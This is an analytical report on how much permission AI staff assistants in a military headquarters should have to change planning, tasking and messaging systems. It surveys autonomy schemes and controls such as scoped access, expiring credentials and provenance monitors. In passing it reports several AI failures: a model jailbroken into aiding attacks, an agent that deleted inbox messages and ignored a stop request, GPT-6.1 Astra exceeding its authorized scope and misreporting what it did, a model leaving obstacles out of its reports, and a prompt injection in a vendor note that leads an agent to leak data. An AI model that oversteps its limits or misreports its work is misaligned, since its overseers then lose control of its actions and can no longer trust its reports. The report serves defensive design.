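To show that the level is a design choice, the paper describes one agent with fixed tools at all five levels. The user always requests a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user picks the sources and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report, with its own data analysis and charts, without asking the user anything along the way.

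A stage-tier assistant needs approval for every item, which is closest to the level 1 rule that the agent acts only when a user invokes it or approves the action. The name "approver" can make level 4 look like the match, but a level 4 agent does most things without asking, and the user may choose beforehand which actions require consent. A headquarters that bought a level 4 agent expecting the stage tier would get one that sends many items that nobody has reviewed.

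Level 5 does not match the permission tiers either. Suppose an assistant reads incoming reports all night and leaves a summary in a private folder. Feng and colleagues would place it at level 5 because it involves nobody, yet it stays within the draft tier. They separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out an intended action, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unattended but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The overnight summarizer is similar, and it does little harm as long as nobody gives it more tools.

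The paper also concedes that the gap between its top two levels can be small. A level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none. The paper lists preventing "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4.

Feng and colleagues want an outside body to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The test would start with the agent working alone, and a user would add help each round until the agent passed. This procedure confuses an agent's ability with how independently its designers let it act, which the paper's own definition keeps separate. An agent might fail the unassisted round because it could not finish the task or because its designers made it wait for consent.

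### What a system can do and what it may do

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by six employees of the oil company ExxonMobil, gives each system two grades. The capability level, from C1 to C5, describes what the system can do, from returning a result when someone calls it to running an entire operation. The allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, describes what the organization lets it do.

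The paper compares this to employment, where a person may be able to do a task alone and still have to ask first. The arrangement is familiar to military staffs, where a captain may write better orders than the officer who signs them but doesn't have the authority to sign them.

The permission levels have informal names that describe the human's part:

- At A1, "hands on," the agent does one bounded task when a person calls it.
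- At A2, "instructions on," the agent gives advice and people carry out every action.
- At A3, "eyes on," the agent carries out multi-step work under supervision. Its actions need approval, or must be reversible, or must come with some other means of limiting harm.
- At A4, "mind on," people set the goals and limits but don't approve individual actions, even irreversible ones.
- At A5, "mind off," people set policies and the agent makes the decisions within them.

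Reviewers begin with the capability grade, which limits the permission level, so a C3 system can receive A3 at most. They then consider the possible impact, whether people could reverse the system's actions, and who would answer for them, and lower the permission level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

ExxonMobil has applied this scheme to two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It rates C4 because it can pursue a goal such as "find and fix data gaps" through several steps, but the company holds it at A3. A person approves the consequential actions because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It rates C3, and the company holds it at A2. Nobody can fully check its conclusions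 against independent data, and engineers can't correct wrongly sized equipment once it is down the well.

These are civilian cases that the company itself reports, and the paper gives no error rates for either system. But they show that an organization can let a tool do less than it is able to and still find it worth using. They also give a reason to rate the assembled system as well as its parts, since each agent in the data-repair system rates only C3 but together they reach C4.

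If an organization grades capability and permission separately, switching to a better model raises the capability grade but not the permission. Zheng and colleagues point out that the organization can also lower the permission when conditions change, without reassessing the system's ability.

Limiting an assistant's permission by its capability is less convincing than distinguishing between the two. A simple script that sends a fuel report to every brigade at 0600 has almost no capability, yet it operates at the send tier every morning and hardly anyone would object. Feng and colleagues accept such cases, since they allow a less capable agent to act alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Zheng and colleagues say much the same in their text, but their table still sets a highest permission for each capability grade. Capability matters most when the task is open-ended, such as finding a new road.

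### Readiness, and whether the evidence still applies

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent report on business software, sets out the scheme closest to the four tiers, with readiness levels from 0 to 4. A level 0 agent runs only in a sandbox, cut off from live systems. At level 1 it may retrieve and summarize approved information, and at level 2 it may prepare actions that a human must approve. At level 3 it may carry out limited actions within a defined authority. Level 4 adds continuous monitoring, safe failure and records that let a reviewer rerun a decision.

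Level 2 covers both drafting and staging, although Sure's main example is clearly staging. A finance agent receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000, and company policy requires further approval for payments above $50,000. The person who asked may create payments but may not approve one that large. The agent therefore prepares the payment and marks it "non-effective," and the payment system does not send it until an approver signs. Levels 3 and 4 both cover sending. A level 4 agent may have no more access than a level 3 agent, only better proof that its controls work.

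Sure also scores the controls on a separate scale, which also runs from 0 to 4. A control that depends on human review scores 1, and one that software enforces scores 3. If a headquarters keeps its assistant at the stage tier through a standing instruction to ask the duty officer, that control scores 1, however careful the officer is, unless the software would stop an unapproved order. Sure's before-and-after scores for the payment case illustrate the method and are not measurements. Sure also acknowledges that the framework can't repair bad identity records or vague policies.

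All of these levels stay fixed until somebody changes them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that an agent's authority should rise and fall with the evidence that supports it. The agent's owner sets a ceiling. Below it, a control program works out the agent's present authority from test results and other evidence, counting only evidence that is valid and applies to current conditions.

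Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests under certain assumptions about the market. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply. The program can then restrict the agent, which had been trading freely, to trading smaller amounts, asking for approval, or only making recommendations. In this report's terms, the agent moves from sending to narrower sending, staging, or drafting. A headquarters could apply the same idea to an assistant that passed its route-planning tests before the enemy began destroying bridges.

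Levels A0 to A4 in Shajari's paper belong to its trading example and are not meant as a universal scale. The autonomy level is one of eleven parts of an agent's authority, which also include the resources the agent may touch, limits on value, the right to delegate and an expiry time. Shajari writes *A* ⪯ *B* when authority *A* is no more permissive than authority *B* in any of these parts. For many pairs, neither *A* ⪯ *B* nor *B* ⪯ *A* is true. For example, one assistant might be free to message any brigade but not to request drones, while another might request drones but message only its own headquarters. A ladder with a single number per assistant would have to rank these two even though neither has the higher permission.

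The evidence for this scheme comes from scripted tests of one trading agent connected to a simulated broker. Shajari claims nothing beyond that domain.

### How the schemes line up with the four tiers

| Scheme | What rises with the level | Read | Draft | Stage | Send |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCSP | Technical ambition | Automated orchestration | Content generation | No separate class | Agentic AI |
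| Braga and colleagues | No single quantity; the type of military work sets the limits | All levels | All levels | Where software carries out an approved recommendation | Tactical alerts that go straight to a unit |
| Feng and colleagues | How little the user does | Any level | Any level | Level 1, if every action needs approval | Possible from level 2, typical of levels 4 and 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Independence the organization allows | A1 or A2 | A2 | A3, with approval | A3 if reversible, A4 and A5 |
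| Sure | Readiness, judged by controls and proof | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 | Levels 3 and 4 |
| Shajari | Authority that current evidence supports | Depends on what the reading discloses | Recommendations only | Mandatory approval | Autonomous execution within limits |

These schemes omit the distinction between drafting and staging more often than any other. Many civilian designers may see little reason to draw it, since a prepared payment and a description of a payment both require the same click. In a headquarters, a tired officer might have to retype forty lines from a draft but could send a staged message by pressing one button.

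Identical labels add to the confusion. *ARYA* (2026), a design for an AI system that models the physical world, also has levels that begin with A, but it does separate the two tiers. At A2 the system proposes an action and a human carries it out. At A3 the system acts after a human approves, which is close to Sheridan and Verplank's level 5. But A3 in the ExxonMobil scheme also covers reversible actions that nobody has approved. If a contract required "A3" without naming the scheme, the supplier could deliver an assistant that sends drone requests by itself, even if the headquarters had meant ARYA's A3, which requires human approval.

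### The rerouting order and the drone request

The two items from the bridge example show how the schemes differ in practice. In this table, Zheng and colleagues' scheme is set at A3 and Sure's at level 3, the lowest level in each that lets an agent act without approval of every item.

| Scheme | Order to reroute the convoy | Request for a drone | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCSP | The AI may carry it out under strict controls | The AI may carry it out under strict controls | Whether the action is combat |
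| Braga and colleagues | Waits for a human | Waits for a human | Whether it affects an operational system |
| Zheng and colleagues | Waits for a human | May go out unapproved if somebody can still cancel it | Whether people can reverse it |
| Sure | Waits unless the duty officer has authority to issue it | Goes out if the duty officer has authority to request drones | Whose authority covers it |

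SCSP's answer is the most permissive, even though its slogan sounds strict. Its examples of agentic AI, gathering missing information and organizing supply convoys, match these two items almost exactly. Braga and colleagues also use a convoy as an example, but their assistant only proposes alternative routes and explains the risks of each.

The ExxonMobil scheme separates the items because only the drone request is easy to cancel. The permission holds only while somebody is supervising, because nobody is there to cancel the request when the duty officer is away from the desk.

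Under Sure, the answer would depend on the division's own rules, not on how difficult or dangerous the task is. A captain on the night shift may be allowed to request a drone but not to issue an order in the commander's name, just as the finance clerk could create a large payment but not approve it.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) grades whole information systems, and its scheme would split the items by how critical each action is. A level 3 system carries out actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision, and only a level 4 system also carries out highly critical ones. Most staffs would rate the order as highly critical. They might rate the drone request as moderate on a quiet night, but as high if it takes away the only aircraft watching the enemy's approach. Whoever rates the actions therefore decides which ones a system at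 each level may carry out.

SCSP's analysts started from the fear of an AI commanding armed drones, the ExxonMobil team from the fear of a mistake that nobody could undo, and Sure from the fear of a payment that nobody had authorized. When setting up each tool, a headquarters can ask whether outsiders will act on the result and whether the staff can undo it before outsiders act. Those two questions cover the ExxonMobil concern but not Sure's, so the headquarters would also need to ask whose authority the assistant is using.

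### The objection that approval comes too late

These schemes all rely, at some level, on a person who approves an item before it takes effect. Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the National Defense University, argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that this is the wrong place for human control. They write mainly about strikes, where the AI may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets by the time a person reviews a proposed strike, so the person chooses only from the options that remain. Approving every intermediate step would restore the choice but give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

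The argument applies equally to staff work. In the bridge example, the duty officer sees one new route. The assistant may have compared five roads and dropped four, perhaps rejecting the best because of a weight limit that engineers have since raised. The officer can refuse the order but can't know about the better road. A lower tier doesn't fix this, because a draft with one route narrows the choice as much as a staged order does.

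Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* also warns that decision-support tools can narrow the options a commander perceives without formally replacing the commander. The size of this effect in a staff is unknown. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) notes that the Army has tried generative AI in planning events and exercises for several years, but calls its true impact on human thinking and decision-making "unexplored."

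Annett and Giordano want designers to build the commander's intent into the software, so that it guides every step instead of only the last one. They describe this with the mathematics of signals, treating an agent's behavior, *A*(*f*), as spread over a range of frequencies. Slow components represent things that rarely change, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and fast components represent reactions to local events. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), preserves the slow components and turns the fast ones up or down to suit the situation. The result, *S*(*f*), is what the agent actually does.

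This describes the aim clearly enough, but the article does not explain how a staff would turn an instruction such as "keep the fuel moving, but stay off the eastern road" into weights, or how a commander would check that the weights were right. It also reports no test of the idea.

Burak Oktenli, writing about autonomous weapons and cyber tools for the Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that the binding check on an action should sit outside the AI, because an enemy who can shape what a model reads can also shape what it treats as permitted. The evidence is a civilian case that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. Attackers had tricked the developer's model into treating their operation as an authorized defensive exercise, and had used it against roughly thirty organizations. Intent that exists only inside the model could fail in the same way. Annett and Giordano write of placing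 intent "within the algorithm" but also across the whole architecture, so it is hard to tell how exposed their design would be to this failure.

Oktenli would have the system pause before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorization arrives. That default suits a strike better than a convoy heading for a broken bridge. Oktenli would let the agent act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, such as collecting more sensor data, which would probably cover the drone request.

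Oktenli also accepts part of the objection. Harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result, and checking each step separately will miss it. Early guidance and final approval therefore serve different purposes, and a headquarters needs both. Proponents of Synthesized Command and Control seem to agree in their longer papers. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, includes mandatory human checks in the model, and the institute's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence* keeps a human in the loop for "commitment-sensitive decisions." An order to reroute a convoy at night is also a commitment, though a small one.

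The brigade at Fort Polk avoided much of the problem because its officers settled the concept before the AI wrote anything, leaving it few options to narrow. A duty officer at 0210 has no time for that, but could tell the assistant what matters before it searches, such as arrival before dawn and no shared roads. The assistant could then list the roads it rejected, with a reason for each, next to the staged order. The list wouldn't include roads the assistant never found, but it would let the officer spot the outdated weight limit before approving the order.

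## Limiting write access to planning, tasking and messaging systems

A list of rejected roads helps the duty officer only if the assistant waits for an answer before it changes anything. The model may not always wait, so the headquarters has to limit what it can change through the software between the model and the live systems. The usual method is scoped write access, which is permission to change only named records, fields, recipients or amounts for a limited time. It follows the security rule of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its task needs.

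Six government cybersecurity agencies gave joint advice on limiting write access in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with two American agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, announced the guidance on April 30 and encouraged defense organizations to adopt it. CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced it on May 1.

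The document offers recommendations and invented civilian scenarios, but no test results. Its strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An order to move a convoy at night is neither, so a headquarters that followed the guidance strictly would not let an assistant stage one. But the document also describes controls for high-stakes actions, so the agencies presumably expect some organizations to use agents for them.

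### An account of its own

If the assistant logs in to the movement table as the duty officer, it can do everything the officer can, and its changes appear under the officer's name even if the officer never saw them. ASD's ACSC therefore recommends that developers give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. The organization should also keep a register of its agents and refuse any key that isn't on it.

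A separate account creates a different problem, which security engineers call the confused deputy. If a clerk in the personnel section has no authority to request a drone but asks the assistant to do it, the request will go through if the tasking system checks only the assistant's rights. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent made them.

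To fix this, the program should run a call only if the assistant's account may make it, the person asking may make it, and the present task needs it. The program refuses the clerk's drone request because the assistant's account may make that call but the clerk may not.

### A pass that expires

A program uses a credential to prove its identity and permissions to another program. Attackers can steal a credential more easily if it never changes or if several agents share it. ASD's ACSC recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete and cover only the resources, operations and times the job needs. For high-impact actions, it recommends issuing a credential only when the agent needs it.

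In the bridge example, the assistant might get a pass at 0203 that lets it propose changes to one convoy's lines in the movement table until 0300. Someone who stole the pass at 0400 couldn't use it. The surrounding program should hold the pass and keep it out of the text the model reads, so the model can't copy it into a message.

An assistant that relies on short-lived passes loses access if the service that issues them goes down. This would affect a field headquarters with an unreliable network more than an office. The duty officer therefore still needs a way to change the table by hand.

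### A check on every call

A policy check is a program that compares each tool call with written rules before the call runs. ASD's ACSC recommends that a central program do this for every request, because permissions checked only at startup go out of date. In its example, an attacker takes over a customer-support agent's scheduling component, and the agent, still relying on an earlier approval, makes account changes that each needed a new check.

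The rules should be ordinary code that compares names, numbers and times. Using a language model to apply them brings back some of the uncertainty they are meant to remove. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a checking program for consumer software in which a language model sorted tools into categories such as sending and deleting, then simulated a ban on each category. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to a human reduced the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%.

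The test set deliberately included difficult tools, so error rates in ordinary use might be lower. Even so, Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. A headquarters assistant might have only a few dozen tools, which staff could label by hand.

The check also has to examine the contents of each call. Yan's classifier labeled each tool once, from its description, so it would have treated a message to the logistics section down the hall the same way as a message to a brigade. The check also has to cover every route to the live system. If the assistant can reach the movement table through a second tool, it can bypass the rules on the first. The table should therefore reject any change from the assistant's account without the checking program's digital signature.

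### A log the assistant can't edit

ASD's ACSC advises organizations to keep agents away from their own logs and to hold any request to delete a log until a human has reviewed it. In its example, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

The programs that carry out the calls should write the log, because the assistant's own account of the night may leave things out. The log also has to be readable. The guidance warns that agents' logs grow long and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find. At a shift change, the incoming officer mainly needs to know which items took effect, who approved them and which calls the program refused. The refused calls show where the assistant tried to go beyond its limits, or where the limits are too tight for the work.

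With all four parts in place, a change to the movement table would go through these steps:

1. At 0203 the duty officer asks the assistant to reroute the convoy. The program records who asked.
2. The credential service issues a pass for proposing changes to that convoy's lines, valid until 0300.
3. The model produces a tool call that gives line 14 a new road and a new crossing time.
4. The policy program confirms that line 14 belongs to the convoy, that the assistant may propose changes to both fields, and that no other unit has booked the road. The rules require approval, so the program enters the change as pending.
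5. The officer compares the old line with the new one and approves the change at 0209.
6. The policy program checks that nobody has altered the line or booked the road in the meantime. It then issues a pass for this one change, and the table makes it live.
7. Each program involved adds its own entries to the log.

The model has no control over whether it waits. If it had tried to change the live table at step 3, the attempt would have failed because its pass covered only proposals.

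### What the headquarters can limit

| Limit | What it settles | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Which entries the assistant may change | The lines for one convoy |
| Field | Which parts of an entry it may change | The road and times, but not the cargo or escort |
| Recipient | Who may receive the result | The waiting brigade's operations desk |
| Amount | How many items, or how much of something | One drone flight |
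| Time | When the permission starts and ends | From 0203 to 0300 |
| Classification | Which information may go to which network | Nothing above the level of the brigade's network |

Amount limits need a running total, since otherwise a limit of one drone per request would allow ten requests for one drone each. Classification limits are harder to write, because a program that only compares labels will miss a sensitive compilation such as the list of weak units in Lee's example.

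Some systems may not support such fine limits. An older planning system might offer only two settings for an account: read everything or write everything. The headquarters could then put a small program in front of it that holds the full write access and passes on only the permitted changes. That program would need careful protection, since anyone who controlled it could rewrite the whole table.

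### A sample policy for the bridge

The policy below is fictional. It assumes that the commander lets the duty officer issue orders that reroute supply convoys and has agreed to let the assistant send one type of drone request by itself.

| | Planning system | Tasking system | Messaging system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Stage | Send if the drone has no other job, otherwise stage | Stage |
| Record | The convoy's lines in the movement table and one new fragmentary order | One new drone request | New messages about this convoy |
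| Field | Road and times | Area, start time and what to look for, but not priority | Text and one attached route summary |
| Recipient | The convoy and the units along its new road | The division's own drone section | The waiting brigade's operations desk |
| Amount | At most ten lines | One flight of up to an hour | Three messages |
| Time | Until 0300 | Until 0300 | Until 0300 |
| Classification | The division's planning network only | The division's tasking network only | Nothing above the level of the brigade's network, and no cargo details |

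A few rules apply to all three systems:

- The program refuses any call that the policy doesn't mention.
- The assistant can't change the policy, its own account or the log.
- An approval covers one exact item and expires after 15 minutes.
- If the duty officer doesn't respond within five minutes, the program alerts the operations officer. No staged item takes effect because a timer has run out.
- Only the operations officer can widen a limit, and the wider limit ends with the shift.

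If the report named the wrong bridge, the policy would still allow every call in the example. The limits can't detect the mistake, but they confine its effects to one convoy, one drone flight and one brigade.

The policy also blocks some useful work. If a second convoy is due at the same bridge at 0400, the assistant can't edit the second convoy's lines until the operations officer, who is probably asleep, widens the limit. The staff will be tempted to set broad limits in advance, which is one way access grows over time.

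### Why an instruction is not a limit

Putting these rules in the assistant's standing instructions would make the right tool call more likely, but the program would still run a wrong one if the model produced it. Instructions such as "change only this convoy's lines", "message only this brigade" and "ask before sending anything" would be much easier to set up, but the model would read them together with the bridge report, the movement table and any incoming messages. Yan recounts a civilian case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

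OpenAI found a related fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, 2026, it said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking back, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization.

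According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles. A permission limit is also an obstacle, so training that makes a model more persistent may make it more likely to exceed its permissions.

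These were a developer's tests of a civilian product, and the press accounts don't say how often the model overstepped. Other versions did better. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version before, was better at staying within its authorized scope than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026) and described its safety tests in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card as reporting results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most tests of whether the model behaves as intended. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

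A headquarters that relied on instructions would have to retest how well the model followed them with each new version. An assistant might also tell the duty officer that the new road is free without mentioning that it couldn't open the table of bookings. The approval screen should therefore take its facts directly from the planning system, not from the assistant's summary.

### Gradual deployment and human approval

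ASD's ACSC recommends that organizations give agents restricted access and little autonomy at first, then expand both in phases. Organizations should use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access and when to reduce it. A division might let its assistant only read and draft for the first month, then stage items during an exercise. It might allow the drone requests once it had records of how often officers corrected them. It would also make sense to move the assistant back a tier whenever the supplier changes the model.

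The guidance leaves each organization to decide how good the results must be before it moves to the next phase. It also warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation, so a good score in a formal test is less reassuring. The division would learn more from the corrections that officers made to staged items during real work.

The guidance says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. It calls for approval before high-impact actions and wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. One of its examples is data leaving the network, which would cover most messages from a division to its brigades.

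For high-stakes actions, the agencies want several agents to agree and a human to approve. Requiring agents to agree may add less protection than it seems to, because agents that run on the same model or rely on the same inaccurate report about the bridge will probably make the same mistake.

The guidance also suggests separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. A headquarters could assign incoming messages to an assistant that has no write access. A misleading message could still affect what that assistant passed on, but the assistant could not change the movement table.

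### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Checks on single calls can miss the problem Oktenli raised, in which harmless-looking steps add up to a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so neither a simple check nor a person looking at the request would see a problem.

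The sample policy has the same gap. It lets the assistant attach a route summary to a message but forbids cargo details. If the assistant builds the summary from the whole movement table, the file may list the ammunition on each truck. A check on the recipient and the number of attachments wouldn't detect this.

To catch such cases, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file came from. If an agent writes a new file *z′* after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file inherits the recorded ancestry, *L*, of every input:

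*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The rule is cautious, because the new file inherits an input's ancestry even if the agent copied nothing from that input. Before an important action, the monitor computes the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and checks it against the user's original restriction. It returns "allowed," "violation," or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown."

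The monitor was tested on simulated office tasks with two small language models. In 120 runs that included an attack, the first model carried out a forbidden action 52 times (43.3%). When the monitor blocked violations and unknowns, the number fell to 6 (5.0%). The second model's total fell from 58 to 7. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The check typically took 24 milliseconds, so it would hardly delay work in a headquarters.

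The monitor depends on a good record of earlier steps. In a separate test, it caught 69 of 80 violations visible only from the history, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps. With part of the event data missing, it caught 51, and blocking every "unknown" result reduced the share of legitimate runs completed to 76.7%. A division's planning, tasking and messaging systems may come from different suppliers, and some may not report everything the assistant does in them. The headquarters would then have to choose between missing some violations and blocking much ordinary work.

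Hossain and colleagues also studied what the person approving an action should see. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups of 20. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
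| Also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals were clearly less common with more information, but the benefit of rearranging that information is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the new display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on several linked steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

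Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Far fewer than half of the requests a duty officer sees would be unsafe, and the researchers expect habit to be the main danger when violations are rare. The monitor blocked most forbidden actions without prompting anyone, so a headquarters would do better to block what it can automatically and have the officer review only the unknown cases.

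### When users write the rules

The sample policy relies on someone senior having written firm rules before the night shift began. Letting each user set their own rules would take less planning, and some civilian products already allow it. Yan tested how well user-set rules protect people from an agent that does more than they asked.

The participants were 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions: 11 were needed for the assigned tasks, and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

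Thirty-four people approved or denied every action. For another 44, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let 8 actions run and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. The other 35 people first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

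| Group | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the assistant asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Language model reviewed first | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Wrote their own rules | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, mainly because 114 of their 140 rules were set to "ask", which left the decision for later. In this group, 148 overreaching actions took effect. Users had approved 133 of them when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

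"Never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without a prompt, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. For private information, "never" would have blocked only overreaching actions, but just 10 of the 35 people chose it. People could not have known this when they wrote the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

The experiment doesn't explain why the rule writers approved so much when asked. They saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask," while the other groups saw a prompt for every overreaching action. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone, after first assigning participants at random. Without those extra people, the rule writers still blocked about 25 percentage points less overreach than the people asked to approve every action, compared with about 20 points in the full sample. The difference from the group with automated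 review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants had no training and nothing at stake, so staff officers might be stricter. But officers might also be more tired, and approval fatigue could make them less strict.

In a headquarters, "ask" amounts to the stage tier. If every tool is set to "ask", the duty officer has to catch every mistake. Yan suggests narrower rules, for instance by recipient or amount, so that users can settle more cases in advance. The sample policy applies such a rule to the convoy message, so the program blocks a message to the wrong brigade and the duty officer cannot approve it by mistake.

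The headquarters would also need to check the log to see whether its rules work, because participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those whose own rules had protected them least.

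## The argument that drafting alone is too slow

Under the sample policy for the bridge, almost every item waits for one duty officer, who may have a telephone ringing and two other problems to deal with. People who want wider permissions for staff assistants object that this throws away most of the speed. Their argument has four premises:

1. Assistants produce staff products far faster than people do.
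2. Human review then sets the pace of the work.
3. A headquarters can't speed up review enough to keep up.
4. In some operations, delay costs more than the errors that review would catch.

If all four are true, the headquarters should let its assistant send some items without approval. A single kind of item that meets the conditions is enough to support this modest conclusion, so pointing out that an attack order needs a commander's signature doesn't refute it.

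### How fast the software is

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments that timed AI planning tools against people. The experiments were called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, and the last two took place at the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, a battle lab in Las Vegas. The people were battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to targets, so the work tested was closer to weapons control than to the work of a division staff. The tools were custom programs that six companies and one Air Force team built in two weeks.

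In the second sprint, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Maj. Gen. Robert Claude in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was therefore about 400 times as fast. Claude added that some of its plans would not have worked because of subtle faults, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley rated the software as about as accurate as the people. Both statements can be true if the people's plans also had faults.

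Advocates often quote figures from the third sprint, in September 2025. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools generated plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Only 48% of the people's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best software.

That comparison favors the software, because it sets the best of several tools against ordinary human performance. *The Machine Staff*, a War on the Rocks commentary on AI in headquarters, notes that the 97% came from a single vendor, which had already cleaned up the spreadsheets and put the written material into usable form. A division that gets a garbled radio report at 0200 would have to do that preparation before the one minute starts. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so the organizers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% is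 therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the kind of fault Claude described. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew something to build on, so people still had to finish them.

The GenAI.mil Task Force claims time savings on work closer to a staff's. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) says the Pentagon set it up in May 2026 as a 180-day pilot that places technical experts in operational units. Capt. Hetrick, its leader, said in November that his team had worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell and built an agent that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk also reported that the team's spot-report agent cut its process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

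Those gains are roughly sevenfold and thirteenfold, far below the ratio in the second Nellis sprint but still large. The task force's stated mission is to speed adoption of generative AI, so it has good reason to publicize its successes. Hetrick's figures also came without error rates or an explanation of how his team measured the times. It is unclear how the remaining 15 hours are spent. If people spend most of them checking and discussing the agent's output, a faster agent won't save much more time.

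The first premise is probably true, then, as far as speed goes. The evidence on quality is much weaker.

### One officer and a queue

Some of the delay at the draft tier is not caused by approval. Suppose a person takes 19 minutes to write an order and an assistant takes one, as in the third sprint. Assume also, using invented figures, that checking the order takes three minutes and that typing it into the planning system and addressing it takes five.

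| Arrangement | Writing | Checking | Entering | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person does everything | 19 | 3 | 5 | 27 |
| Draft tier | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Stage tier | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Send tier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The assistant's drafting saves 18 minutes per item, staging saves another five, and sending saves the last three. A staff that finds drafting alone too slow should therefore try staging first, which removes the typing and keeps the approval. With staging, an officer can clear 20 items an hour instead of the seven or eight possible when each takes eight minutes to check and type.

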